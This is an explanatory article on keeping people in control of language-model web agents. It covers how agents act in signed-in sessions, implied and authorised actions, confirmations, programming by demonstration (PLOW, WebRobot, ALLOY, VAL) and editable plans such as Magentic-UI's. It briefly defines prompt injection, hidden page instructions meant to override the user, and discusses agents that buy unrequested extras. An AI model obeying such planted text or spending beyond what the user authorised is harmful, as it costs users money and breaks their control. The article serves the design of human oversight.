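# Keeping people in control of language-model agents that act on websites: demonstrations, rules, confirmations and implied actions

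## How web agents act and where a person can step in

A web agent is a system in which a language model operates websites for a person. The model reads a page, chooses a click or keystroke, has software carry it out, and repeats until the task is done. Web agents use the same pages, buttons and forms as human visitors, so they can work on sites whose owners never planned for them. *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced an early web agent from OpenAI, which the company folded into ChatGPT six months later. OpenAI's newer agents include "dots", assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between chats. Since 2 December 2026, a dot has been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords once the user approves, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

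An agent that can sign in and make purchases can buy the wrong thing with the user's money. Suppose a user types, "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday." The agent opens a travel site that requires an account, preselects travel insurance, and shows a pre-ticked marketing consent box, none of which the user mentioned.

### The loop

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* that popular open-source agents follow a common cycle. Software collects a description of the current page and puts it into a prompt with the user's goal and instructions on how to reply. The model replies with the next action, such as a click on the "Destination" field, and a browser-automation program performs it. The software then collects a new description, and the cycle repeats until the model concludes that it has reached the goal, so by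 default nobody else checks whether the job is finished.

The description of the page can take several forms. A screenshot shows the visible part of the page, and the model responds with coordinates to click. Anything further down is missing until the agent scrolls. The options in some dropdown menus are also missing, because the browser draws them outside the page. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a model that clicked one such menu nine times and gave up.

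Page code is the HTML from which the browser builds the page. It includes off-screen parts, but it is long, so developers often keep only the elements that seem relevant. It can also differ from what a person sees. For example, Han found sites that store digits as rare characters, which only the site's own font displays as readable numbers.

Browsers generate an accessibility tree, a shortened outline of the page, for screen readers and other assistive software. On a well-built site, it lists each control with its type, label and current setting, such as a checkbox labelled "Add travel insurance" and marked "checked".

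Developers combine these forms. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes tests of models on the accessibility tree alone and on the tree plus screenshots. Some systems draw labels over the screenshot so that the model can refer to an element by its label instead of estimating its coordinates.

If the "Pay" button on the Lisbon site's checkout page is visible without scrolling but the insurance box is not, an agent that works from screenshots can pay without receiving an image of the box. An agent that works from the tree receives the word "checked", though this may not affect the model's decision.

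Ordinary code, which engineers call the harness, also connects the model to the browser. Han divides its work into four stages: turning the model's reply into an action, executing the action, reporting the result back, and supplying the next view. Any stage can fail even when the model's decision is sound. In Han's own agent, the service that ran the model shrank the screenshots before the model received them, so every click landed at three quarters of the intended coordinates. In another case, a click inside an embedded frame worked, but the harness reported no change, so the model abandoned the action. On a payment page, such a false report could lead an agent to pay twice.

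### Acting as the user

Most tasks worth delegating to an agent require a login. When a person signs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The site's server treats any request with that cookie as coming from the account holder. The period during which the server accepts the cookie is called a session. An agent operating within a session can do anything the account allows, including using saved cards, stored addresses and loyalty points.

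An agent can work in a signed-in session through a separate browser or by sharing the user's own. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a remote computer and keeps its cookies separate from those on the user's device. The user signs in once through a secure form that hides the password from the model, and the agent can reuse the session for later tasks until it expires. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* mentions a Chrome extension that can use a session in which the user has already signed in.

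Either way, the site records the agent's clicks as the user's own. However, OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests cryptographically so that site operators can verify that they come from ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Some companies don't want agents on their sites at all. United Airlines said on 11 November 2026 that it was banning AI agents from booking flights for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. Where a site does allow agents, a signature identifies the software but doesn't show whether the user wanted a particular purchase. The site's own safeguards, such as an "Are you sure?" prompt at checkout, don't help much either, because the agent is the one that clicks "Yes".

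### What agents can do, and what can go wrong

Short tasks on familiar sites are close to solved. Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists the best agent at 99.19% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks such as form filling, shopping and travel lookup on 15 popular live websites. Agents fail more often on harder tests. In the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), one model completed 73.3% of the tasks that required changing something on a test website and 35.4% of the tasks that spanned several sites. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated whole pieces of work, such as a trip plan or a product comparison, and the two best agents each passed 54.55% of 77 tasks.

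Success rates don't measure how serious the failures are. An agent that books a non-refundable flight for the wrong Friday has spent the user's money, but that failure counts the same as finding no flight to Lisbon, which only wastes some time.

An agent may also misread what the user wants, since people leave out what they take for granted. In an example from Huang and colleagues, someone moving from Florida to Minnesota would expect advice on cold weather without asking for it. An attacker can also mislead the agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, an email or a document in the hope that the model will follow them instead of the user's. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards do not remove this risk. A shop may also use a dark pattern, which is an interface design that steers people towards an outcome they would not otherwise choose. Ersoy and colleagues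 describe a pop-up with a small "x" that closes the window and a large blue button that starts a free trial, which later charges the customer's card. The pop-up is designed to steer people, but an agent has to get past it too.

### What the user said and what the booking involves

The request for a flight to Lisbon has five parts: the user wants a flight, to Lisbon, on Friday, at the lowest price, and wants the agent to book it as well as find it.

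The list of things left unsaid is longer:

- the departure airport, and whether the ticket is one-way or return
- which Friday, and whether the flight should leave or land on that day
- whether "cheapest" includes a suitcase, and whether a saving of €5 justifies a night at an airport
- a price above which the agent should come back and ask
- which card to use, and whether the fare must be refundable
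- whether to open an account, with which email address, and under what terms
- travel insurance and marketing emails

Some of these gaps in the user's request are harmless. A user who lives in Manchester and has flown from there ten times would be surprised if the agent asked which airport to leave from. Other gaps have no obvious answer, and the agent either asks or guesses.

An action is *authorised* if the user's request or permission covers it, either explicitly or by fair implication. For example, an instruction to book a flight authorises the agent to pay the fare, even if the user doesn't mention payment, because booking a flight requires paying for it.

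A *consequential action* changes something outside the agent's view of the page. Submitting a passenger form is consequential because it puts a name and a date of birth into a company's database, while sorting flights by price only rearranges a list on the screen. OpenAI uses a narrower definition to describe when its cloud browser should stop for approval. It covers actions that are hard to reverse, or that commit the user financially, legally or in some other real-world way. A payment meets both definitions, but a marketing consent, which the user can withdraw with a click, clearly meets only the broader one.

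*Page state* means the selections, settings and saved choices on the website when the agent acts. Here it includes the preselected insurance and the ticked consent box, and perhaps a saved card or a currency setting from an earlier visit. The same click can have different effects depending on the page state. Say the flight costs €80 and the insurance €18, while another site sells a comparable flight for €90 with no extras. If the agent clicks "Pay" without removing the preselected insurance, the total is €98, and the supposedly cheapest flight costs more than the alternative.

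An *implied action* is an action or a consequence that the user never stated but that follows from the instruction, from a demonstration or from the state of the page. Being implied does not make an action authorised, as the steps of the booking show:

| Step | Where it comes from | Consequential? | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for Friday flights to Lisbon | Stated | No | Yes |
| Submit the passenger's name and date of birth | Implied by "book" | Yes | Yes, by fair implication |
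| Pay the fare | Implied by "book" | Yes | Yes, though the user set no limit |
| Open an account | Implied by the site's requirement | Yes | Open to dispute |
| Buy travel insurance | Implied by page state | Yes | No |
| Agree to marketing emails | Implied by page state | Yes | No |

The account row is the hard one to classify. This site requires an account to make a booking, which suggests that the user's instruction covers creating one. But the user could have gone to another site, and might have preferred to if asked.

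### Before, during and after the task

A person can step in before the agent starts, while it works, or after it finishes. In a purchase, for example, the person can still change anything before the agent starts, but neither of them has seen the checkout page. After the agent finishes, there may be a full record of what it did, but the money has already been spent.

A person may also have a control but not be able to use it well. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) divides the design of such agents into four areas: the user's requests, the explanation of what the agent is doing, the user's means of control, and the user's expectations of the agent. Using the controls well depends heavily on the explanations and expectations, because the user has to know when to stop the agent.

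Before the task starts, the user can give a *demonstration*, a recorded example of a person doing the task, from which the system derives a procedure it can repeat. For this to work, the user must know which parts of the recording the system will generalise. In a recorded trip booking, "Lisbon" and "Friday" should change from trip to trip, while a click that removes the insurance should be repeated every time. If the site in the recording offered no insurance, the system can't learn that click from it.

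The user can also correct an *editable program*, which is a procedure stored as code, blocks or plain-language steps. To do this, the user must be able to predict what each step will do on a live page. For example, whether a harmless-looking step such as "press Continue" is safe depends on which boxes are ticked above the button.

A *standing rule*, such as "never buy extras" or "ask before opening an account", covers a class of actions in advance. Operator already accepted custom instructions for all sites or for particular ones, such as a preferred airline on a booking site. Whoever writes a rule has to foresee when it will matter and know how the agent will classify what it finds on a site, for example whether it will count a seat reservation as an extra.

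A *plan* is the list of steps the agent proposes for one task before it acts. The user must know enough about the site to notice what the plan leaves out. For the Lisbon trip, "Search, choose the cheapest flight, enter details, pay" is a sensible plan, but it leaves out the insurance.

**During the task.** A *confirmation* is a pause in which the agent asks the user to approve or refuse one action. The user needs to know what will happen if they approve, what it will cost and whether it can be undone. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that users of ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots make purchases, review the items and the total, pick a card and approve with a security check such as a fingerprint. A user should be able to spot the insurance from the items and the total. But a user who looks only at items and prices would have no reason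 to suspect the marketing consent, because it costs nothing.

*Watching* means following the agent's steps as they happen. The watcher must know what a normal booking looks like, see the relevant part of the page, and react before the next click. They also have to be present, but much of the appeal of OpenAI's cloud browser is that it keeps working after the user has closed the computer.

*Taking over* means that the user operates the browser in the agent's place. OpenAI's agents ask for this when they get stuck, and Xcelcor reports that changing a password or transferring money requires it. The user continues from the state the agent left the site in, so someone who takes over at the payment form needs to know what the agent selected on earlier pages and which boxes it left unchanged.

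**After the task.** *Review* means checking what the agent did, using a *trace*, the record of its steps, reasons and screenshots shown to the user. Dots have an activity view where the user can open a task and look through its steps. The user has to compare the trace with what they wanted, and know what can still be reversed and by when. They can withdraw a marketing consent at any time and may have a few days to cancel insurance, but often can't get a refund on the cheapest fare.

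The record also has to show which terms the site displayed and what the agent chose. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which examines online purchases by agents from the merchant's side, points out that only the agent has a record of the terms displayed when it decides. If the trace for the Lisbon trip reads "flight booked, €98", the user can see that they paid €18 more than the €80 fare, but not whether the agent or the site selected the insurance, which they may need to know to get the money back.

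## Teaching by demonstration

Programming by demonstration lets a person create a program by demonstrating a task once or a few times instead of writing code. Vaughan's *Record and Replay* (2026) dates this research ambition to the mid-1980s. Early macro recorders replayed each click exactly as recorded and broke when something on the screen moved.

People often know how to do a routine task but can't describe it well. By demonstrating it to the software, they can show both the result and the method they want.

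### From a recording to a procedure

Suppose a user demonstrates a search for a Friday flight to Lisbon and wants the agent to repeat it for Rome next month. The software first records the user's actions. A browser produces an event for every click and keystroke, and many of these events are useless. *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder that keeps clicks, selected and typed text, submitted forms and page visits. It discards clicks on empty background and half-finished typing, and it stores details of each element the user acted on, such as its type and value.

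The software then has to record which element each click referred to, using a description that will still find that element later. It can store the element's full path through the page code, roughly "the second link in the fourth box", but that path may lead to a different element after the site adds a banner. A looser description, such as "the element that the code labels as a phone number", keeps working after more changes to the page but may match several elements. *WebRobot* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that records full paths and then searches for looser alternatives.

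Each value in the recording is either a constant, which stays the same every time, or a parameter, which the user will want to change. "Lisbon" is clearly a parameter. "1 adult" could be either, because the user may always travel alone or may have been alone only this time.

Repetition raises a similar problem. If the user copies the prices of the first two flights, the procedure might be "copy two prices" or "copy every price". If it is "copy every price", the software must also determine whether to continue to the next page of results and when to stop.

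Finally, the software replays the procedure with new values. It has to find every element again on pages that may have changed since the recording.

### Why one recording fits several procedures

Say the user clicks the third flight in the list. It costs €80, which is the lowest price, and the airline is called Norte. A month later the same search returns the same three invented airlines in a different order and at different prices. Three procedures that match the recording now choose three different flights:

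| Procedure | Flight chosen in the recording | Flight chosen a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Click the third flight | Norte, €80 | Meridian, €110 |
| Click the cheapest flight | Norte, €80 | Solair, €70 |
| Click the Norte flight | Norte, €80 | Norte, €130 |

All three procedures reproduce the recording exactly, so checking them against it can't distinguish them. A second demonstration would help. If the user clicks Solair at €70, only "click the cheapest flight" still fits out of the three. But "click the cheapest flight before noon" would also fit if both flights left in the morning.

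*Supporting Co-adaptive Human-Agent Relationship through Programming by Demonstration using Existing GUIs* (Li, Labutov and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a user who taps one restaurant in a list in a phone app. The software records the tap but has to infer why the user chose that restaurant. The user may have wanted that particular restaurant, which is called Spork, or whichever one was first in the list, cheapest, promoted or offering bonus points.

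### Four systems from before today's agents

Researchers were working on this problem long before large language models could operate a browser. Four of their systems each dealt with a different part of it.

PLOW (Procedure Learning On the Web) had the user explain a task aloud while demonstrating it. *Going beyond PBD*, a 2009 workshop paper by Jung, Allen and colleagues, shows how the user's wording helped PLOW separate constants from parameters. When a user said, "Let me show you how to find hotels near an address", PLOW treated "an address" as an input that would change. When the user said "Put hotels" and typed "hotels", the spoken word matched the typed one, so PLOW stored it as a constant. "The zipcode" referred to part of the address, so PLOW linked the two.

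The user's explanation also helped PLOW find things on the page. If the user said "Put the city here", PLOW looked near the box for the word "city" or a related word such as "town", and stored the box's position relative to that text. It could then find the box after a redesign, as long as the area around it had not changed much.

To teach a loop, the user highlighted the search results and said they were a list. PLOW split the list into entries, and the user pointed out the hotel's name in one of them. PLOW then extracted the names from the rest, and the user could correct it by saying "This is wrong" and giving another example. PLOW asked when to stop, and accepted answers such as "Get two pages" or "Until the distance is greater than 2 miles".

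Actions alone can't teach a condition, as Jung and colleagues explain. If the user's rule is "if X, do Y, otherwise do Z", the recording contains either Y or Z, and it doesn't contain X. PLOW relied on the user to say what X was. An independent agency tested PLOW for a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and graded it 2.82 out of 4 in 2006 and 3.27 in 2007. Both grades exceeded the project's goals, but they measure the whole system rather than the contribution of the spoken explanations.

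SUGILITE, the system behind the Spork example, works in Android apps rather than on websites. It compares the words of a request with the user's on-screen choices. For "order a venti cappuccino", it matches "venti" to the cup-size menu and "cappuccino" to the list of drinks. It also reads the other options in both menus, so the same demonstration can work for a different size or drink. But it can't match a choice that the user didn't put into words, such as the tap on Spork. Li and colleagues therefore proposed letting users talk during the demonstration, expecting that someone choosing on price would naturally say "the cheapest one".

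WebRobot builds its program while the user is still working. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a user wants the address and phone number of every Subway restaurant near a list of zip codes. She enters the first code, clicks the search button and copies the details of two restaurants. After those six actions, WebRobot has a program with a loop and shows the action it would take next. She accepts a couple of these predictions, and WebRobot then finishes the page by itself.

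The program stops there because she hasn't shown it how to turn the page. She clicks "next page" and copies two more restaurants, and later clicks "next page" again. WebRobot then puts the first loop inside a second one that covers all the pages. When she enters the second zip code and searches, WebRobot adds a third loop for the zip codes. By that point she has demonstrated 14 of the first 108 actions.

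WebRobot guesses a loop from two repetitions, then checks whether it reproduces more of the recording. It does this by simulation instead of running the program in the browser, because a wrong guess could have unwanted effects on a live site. Dong and colleagues report that WebRobot automated most of 76 test tasks effectively, and that eight people in a user study could use it.

Approving predicted actions lets the user stop a wrong one before it happens, but it doesn't confirm that the program is right. If the third flight is also the cheapest, the user will approve the click whether the program's rule is to choose the third flight or the cheapest one. WebRobot can display several candidate actions for the user to choose from, but this helps only when the competing programs predict different next actions.

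*DiLogics* (Pu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) builds on WebRobot to handle inputs that need different actions on the page. An event planner might have a spreadsheet in which every row has an employee number but only some rows mention a diet or a seating preference, so a single loop can't handle them all. DiLogics splits each row into separate requests and has the user demonstrate each type. It then matches later requests to the demonstrated ones by meaning, so it can handle different wording.

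When a request resembles nothing in its catalogue, DiLogics returns control to the user and asks for another demonstration instead of guessing. Ten people with no experience of web automation used it on four data-entry tasks and created working programs for all four. Asking for another demonstration is a useful safeguard, but only an unfamiliar request in the input file triggers it, so it wouldn't catch a new insurance offer on the booking page.

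### How ALLOY turns a demonstration into a workflow

ALLOY, a Chrome extension released in October 2025, combines demonstrations with language-model agents. It records what the user does and draws the procedure as a graph in a side panel. Each node is a subtask, such as "search for flights", rather than a single click.

Three language-model agents produce the graph. One reads the recording and extracts the user's goal, interests and constraints, along with every concrete value, such as a city or date. Another summarises the clicks as higher-level actions and groups them into phases. The third, a synthesiser, combines the two results into as few subtasks as it can.

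Every subtask comes with written instructions. Li and colleagues' prompt for the synthesiser includes an example, a flight-search node that lists its purpose, the cities and date to enter, the results it should produce, and what must be true before it starts. It then gives the steps and a fallback, which is to press Enter if the "Search" button isn't visible.

When the user runs the workflow, a separate browser agent carries out each subtask. The connections between nodes set the order, and independent subtasks run at the same time. The agents share a history, so an agent comparing hotels can use what an earlier agent found.

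Users can add, delete or reconnect nodes, rewrite a node's instructions, or re-record a single node. They can also save the workflow and adapt it by typing a request like "plan a trip to Paris instead of Tokyo". One agent then replaces the specific values with placeholders, and another fills them in to match the new request. If the request leaves something open, the second agent may choose a reasonable default, which it must list in a notes field.

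At this stage, ALLOY can lose a click that mattered to the user, such as one that removed the travel insurance. ALLOY prompts its second agent to leave out detailed steps and keep a general description of the task, which makes the workflow easier to use on another site.

Li and colleagues tested ALLOY with 12 people aged 20 to 24, all but one of whom had used web agents before. Each person did three tasks: writing social media posts about a trip, planning a weekend away, and gathering news about US visa policy. They did one task with ALLOY, one by building a workflow by hand in the same editor, and one by writing a prompt for a single agent. Four people therefore tried each combination of task and method. The participants judged for themselves whether the result was satisfactory, and these are the numbers who were satisfied on the first attempt:

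| Task | ALLOY | Workflow built by hand | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Weekend trip | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Visa policy news | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

These numbers are too small to rank the methods. ALLOY's lead over prompts comes entirely from the social media task, the easiest of the three, for which several participants said prompts felt more straightforward. On the trip, the task closest to a booking, ALLOY did worst.

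ALLOY's advantage is clearer in the ratings. For the two harder tasks, participants rated their overall experience at 6.13 out of 7 with ALLOY and 4.00 with prompts. They also rated their own success higher with ALLOY, at 6.13 against 4.63, even though it satisfied five of eight people at the first attempt and prompts satisfied six. This may be partly because participants could keep trying until they were satisfied, and one person using prompts gave up.

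All 12 participants adapted their ALLOY workflow to a similar task within two attempts, for example by changing Chicago to New York. The researchers designed the new tasks to have the same structure as the old ones, so this result is little evidence of what happens when a site presents something new.

Participants rated ALLOY's workflows 6.5 out of 7 for being understandable, but 5.5 for control over how ALLOY generated and ran them. Two of the 12 said they noticed the graph changing while they demonstrated. Most preferred to finish first and make corrections afterwards. One person found out that an agent had used the wrong departure information only by reading the final output, and then corrected the instructions. Correcting afterwards works when the task is only to look for tickets, as it was here, but it would have been too late if the agent had bought them.

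Li and colleagues acknowledge that ALLOY works from a single example of a task, without conditions, loops or recovery from errors. It mainly captures how people act and leaves out much of the context that would explain why. Because it keeps detailed logs, its recordings may contain passwords or private pages.

### Recording features in commercial agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released features that record a person demonstrating a task. The features convert the recording into a *skill*, a file of plain-language instructions that the agent can load when it does similar tasks.

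OpenAI added its version to the Codex app on 18 June, according to Vaughan. The user demonstrates a task on a Mac, and Codex drafts a skill that covers when to use it, the inputs it needs, the steps to follow and how to check the result. OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* gives expense reports and time-off requests as examples, and says users can inspect and edit the skill. At launch, the feature was not available in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland.

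Codex can complete a task that a user demonstrated on a website without repeating the recorded clicks. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* explains that it can use any tools it has, including browser actions and plugins that connect it to other services. OpenAI advises users to state their goal before recording and to add "hidden preferences" afterwards, such as naming conventions and decision points.

Anthropic's feature followed in July, according to Sood's *Forget prompts* (2026). It belongs to Cowork, the part of the Claude desktop app that carries out longer tasks. The recording can last about ten minutes and includes the screen, clicks, typing and, if the user wants, their voice. Claude then proposes a new skill or changes to an existing one, which the user can read before saving. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* recommends talking during the recording, because the screen alone doesn't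 show why someone skips a step or how they choose between two options. PLOW's users similarly talked during their demonstrations in the 2000s.

Anthropic's browser extension has a separate recorder. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the recorder works only in the older side panel, not when the panel runs as a Cowork session. Users can save a recorded workflow as a shortcut and schedule it to run daily or weekly, so the agent may replay it when nobody is watching.

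新智元's *录一遍就完事了！手把手带一次，AI学会替你填表刷网页* (2026) describes BrowserBC, an open-source tool that records the user's actions together with screenshots, page code, error messages and the final state of the task. A model writes a skill from this material, and a smaller, cheaper model can then carry it out.

### What a demonstration leaves out

A demonstration is a good way to show the order of steps and the sites that someone prefers. In an example from Li and colleagues, a shopper comparing phones checks the manufacturer's site for specifications and prices, then looks for reviews on Reddit. If she had typed "research this phone", the agent would have had to guess both the sites and the order. One participant in their study said that doing a task yourself involves "some personal value judgment" that a prompt might not express. *ReUseIt* (2025) describes a system called Agent Workflow Memory, which builds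 routines from an agent's own past runs. Those runs contain the agent's choices of method instead of the user's.

The user's reasons are harder to recover. Two users can leave identical recordings even if one picks Norte because it is cheap and the other picks it for the loyalty points.

A demonstration also leaves out conditions that didn't arise during the recording. The user might refuse to pay more than €150 for a flight, or might take a train if all the flights were at night. But on the day of the recording there was a daytime flight for €80, so neither condition came up.

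People also make decisions without touching anything. For example, a user may read an offer of travel insurance, decide against it, and leave the box empty. ALLOY's recorder logs only actions, so it misses this decision. A video would show the empty box, but it would look the same if the user had never seen the offer. On another site the box may already be ticked, and an agent that copies the recorded clicks will press "Continue" and buy the insurance.

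A recording of a task done correctly also can't show what the agent must never do. Ten bookings without insurance suggest that the user doesn't usually buy it, but the user still has to say whether they would mind the agent buying it once, and whether the agent should ask first.

### Letting the model infer the rest

Defenders of the newer systems can reply that a language model fills many of these gaps by itself. It can infer that travellers tend to care about price, that a date usually changes between trips, and that someone who unticks an insurance box probably doesn't want insurance on other sites either. Li and colleagues argue that models' reasoning abilities suit them to working out goals and constraints from what people do. This is a real advance on macro recorders, which could not interpret what a button was for.

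A recording can fit several explanations equally well, and the model has to choose one. One of ALLOY's prompts contains a sample summary of a flight booking that includes the step "select cheapest flight". In such a recording, the user clicks on a flight, and "cheapest" is the model's explanation for the click. Once that explanation is in the workflow, it looks just like an instruction from the user, and the agent will follow it on every later trip. If the user actually chose the flight for its departure time, they can catch the mistake only by reading that line or noticing the wrong booking.

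The products give users a chance to read what the model inferred. Claude's proposal card lets them expand the skill's content before saving it, but they can also save it without looking. Even a careful reader may overlook a plausible phrase like "cheapest flight", particularly if the flight they chose was the cheapest.

A test run may not reveal the error either. In the phone-shopping example, the user checks her workflow by running it on the same phone she used in the demonstration. With the Lisbon booking, a test on the original list would select Norte at €80 under all three procedures. The user would need to try a list where the third flight, the cheapest flight and the Norte flight are three different flights, and stop the agent before it pays.

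## Programs and plans the user can read and edit

A user who can read and edit a stored procedure can fix a mistake once, and the fix applies to every later run. If the model has wrongly inferred "select cheapest flight" from a demonstration, the user can change that line to "select a flight that leaves before noon".

With a prompt, the model works out the steps again each time. The user has no procedure to inspect beforehand, and an agent that unticks the insurance box when booking one trip may overlook it on the next. In *Agents on a LEASH*, Michelson, Bibal and Minton (2026) gave Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, the same prompt three times. The task was to screen five sample papers on a private copy of a journal's submission site. Comet got everything right in one run and scored 60% in another. In the remaining run it got stuck on a PDF, went to invented web addresses six times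 and never finished. Three runs are too few to show how often Comet fails, and Michelson and colleagues call the comparison illustrative.

Ordinary code that carries out a stored procedure follows the same instructions every time, but the results can differ if the page has changed.

### Making a program readable

Code is the most powerful way to store a procedure but the hardest for most people to read. *MIWA* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which participants took more than 50 minutes to automate one web task with Selenium, a popular library for controlling browsers.

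Rousillon, a tool by Sarah Chasins and colleagues, creates a program from a user's demonstration and displays it as blocks, in the style of the teaching language Scratch. The program can include loops inside loops, and the user can edit the blocks directly. The user still has to understand loops and variables, and Rousillon gives variables names like "list_2". One person who tried it said that reading a complicated program in blocks was almost like reading code.

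MIWA explains the program in numbered sentences. It uses an extended version of WebRobot's algorithm, but WebRobot never showed users the program it had built. Fixed rules generate each sentence from a command in the code, without a language model. A command to click a button becomes "Click" plus the button's label, and a command to copy a phone number becomes "Get the text of PHONE" if the user has named that column "PHONE".

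In MIWA, the user can hover over "PHONE" to highlight every matching number on the page, or run the program one step at a time. To fix an error, they change the recorded action that caused it instead of editing the code, and MIWA rebuilds the program.

Chen and colleagues compared the two tools with 24 computer science students, who each did one data-collection task with MIWA and another with Rousillon. Tasks took an average of 3 minutes 58 seconds with MIWA and 8 minutes 44 seconds with Rousillon. Fifteen participants got stuck after making editing errors in Rousillon and restarted it. Participants rated their confidence in the finished program at 6.50 out of 7 with MIWA and 5.58 with Rousillon. Three experienced participants preferred Rousillon because they could edit the program itself.

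The study compared whole tools, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the explanations. The participants were also all computer scientists, and copying data from a page has few side effects.

On a booking site, an explanation such as "Click CONTINUE" would leave out a ticked insurance box above the button. MIWA's programming language also has no "if", so a user who noticed the box couldn't add "if the insurance box is ticked, untick it".

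### VAL: using the language model only to translate

Lawley and MacLellan (2024), in *VAL*, describe a system that people teach by typing ordinary instructions. VAL stores each task as a tree: the task divides into smaller tasks, and those divide further until they reach actions that VAL could perform from the start. Ordinary code runs the teaching process and calls a language model only for narrow jobs with words:

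1. **Split the instruction.** The model divides it into single steps in the right order. It replaces words like "it" with what they refer to, and turns "twice" into two steps.
2. **Match each step to a known action.** The model picks an action from VAL's list or reports that none fits.
3. **Fill in the objects.** If the action is "move to", the model chooses what to move to from the objects in the game.
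4. **Check the match.** The model turns the chosen action back into a sentence, then compares that sentence with the user's words. VAL discards the match if the meanings differ.
5. **Ask about anything unknown.** VAL asks "How do I ...?" and puts the answer through the same process from the beginning, which may lead to further questions.
6. **Generalise and store.** Once every part comes down to known actions, the model names the new task and decides which details may vary. VAL then adds the task to its list.

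Suppose a user types "Cook an onion". VAL asks how, and the user explains that it should get an onion, put it in the pot and turn the pot on. VAL hasn't been taught how to get an onion either, so it asks again. The user tells it to go to the onion and press the space bar, both of which it can already do. If VAL stores the onion as a detail that can change, it can later cook a tomato without asking how.

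VAL doesn't use the language model to carry out a stored task or display its knowledge. When Lawley and MacLellan gave a model the whole job, it made up plausible actions that the game doesn't allow, such as washing a knife.

They tested VAL with 12 people, who taught it to make onion soup in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. All had at least "a lot" of programming experience. During the test, users took over the checking in step 4. VAL showed them how it had split, matched, filled in and generalised their instructions, and they approved or corrected each result. An undo button returned both the game and VAL's knowledge to the previous point where VAL had asked for input.

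Nine people taught VAL the whole recipe. Two got as far as cooking the soup, and one completed nothing. Software crashes stopped two of these three. These are the shares of results that users approved:

| Job | Approved by users |
|---|---|
| Splitting the instruction | 93% |
| Matching to a known action, with GPT-3.5-turbo | 82% |
| Matching to a known action, with GPT-4 | 97% |
| Filling in the objects | 88% |
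| Deciding which details may vary | 81% |

Small error rates add up. Even with GPT-4, an instruction with one known action would get through the first three jobs without a correction about 79% of the time, if errors in those jobs were independent. Ten of the 12 participants used undo, a median of six times.

Many participants found the confirmations tedious, partly because VAL prompted them again for commands they had already approved, such as "press space". Lawley and MacLellan calculated that the automatic check in step 4 would have accepted 79% of the matches that users approved and only 1% of those they rejected. They estimated that it could remove about four fifths of the confirmations for matching.

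Some of VAL's errors involved actions the user had left unstated. The model sometimes matched "get an onion" to "move to". Getting an onion requires moving to it, but VAL would not have picked it up. Another user asked whether VAL would face an object after moving to it. No instruction had specified this, VAL had no access to the information, and its reply was confusing.

VAL's separation of translating from acting would suit a web agent, but other parts of the design would need to change. VAL performs each action as soon as it works out what to do, because early testers found it confusing to wait until they had taught a whole task. A web agent that learned this way could pay for a flight before the user had finished explaining how to book one, and an undo button wouldn't return the money. VAL also can't learn conditions, and it couldn't edit one step of its current plan when a user asked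 it to.

### Magentic-UI's plan editor

An agent that drafts a plan doesn't need the user to teach it anything in advance. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the July 2025 version of an open-source research prototype from Microsoft. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, assigns work to other agents, including WebSurfer, which operates a browser, and Coder, which writes and runs code.

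The Orchestrator drafts a plan for the user's task, first asking a question if the request is unclear. Each step has a title, details and the name of an agent. If the user asks for a spreadsheet of recent research papers, for example, WebSurfer finds the papers in step one and Coder creates the file in step two. The user can rewrite the steps, ask for changes in a message, or request a new plan. The Orchestrator starts work only when the user presses "Accept" or types "accept".

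While the agents work, the Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the plan still makes sense. If not, it drafts a new one and submits it for the user's approval. Afterward, a language model can turn the record of the task, including the user's messages, into a saved plan. The user can edit that plan, run it again, or attach it to a new request as a guide.

Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans in Python, which can express almost any procedure, but chose plain-language steps because users can understand them more easily. The user and the Orchestrator also work from the same text, so the system doesn't have to translate the user's edits into another format. These plans are less flexible than Python programs because each is a simple sequence of steps.

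A plain-language plan also leaves the model to interpret each step as it goes. WebSurfer can take several browser actions for one request, and the median plan had only two steps on three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used. If a plan for the Lisbon trip reads "Find the cheapest Friday flight" and "Book it", the model has to decide during the second step what to do about the account, the insurance and the marketing emails. Magentic-UI's separate action guard asks for approval before some actions.

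The formats described so far compare as follows:

| Format | Example | What the user must understand | What it can express | What determines the clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Selenium script | A programming language and page code | Loops, conditions and calculations | The code |
| Blocks | Rousillon | Loops and variables | Loops inside loops | The code behind the blocks |
| Explained code | MIWA | Numbered sentences | Loops inside loops, but no conditions | The code behind the sentences |
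| Task tree | VAL | Task names and their parts | Tasks made of smaller tasks, but no conditions | The stored actions |
| Plain-language steps | Magentic-UI | Ordinary sentences | Whatever the model can interpret, in a set order | A language model, during the task |

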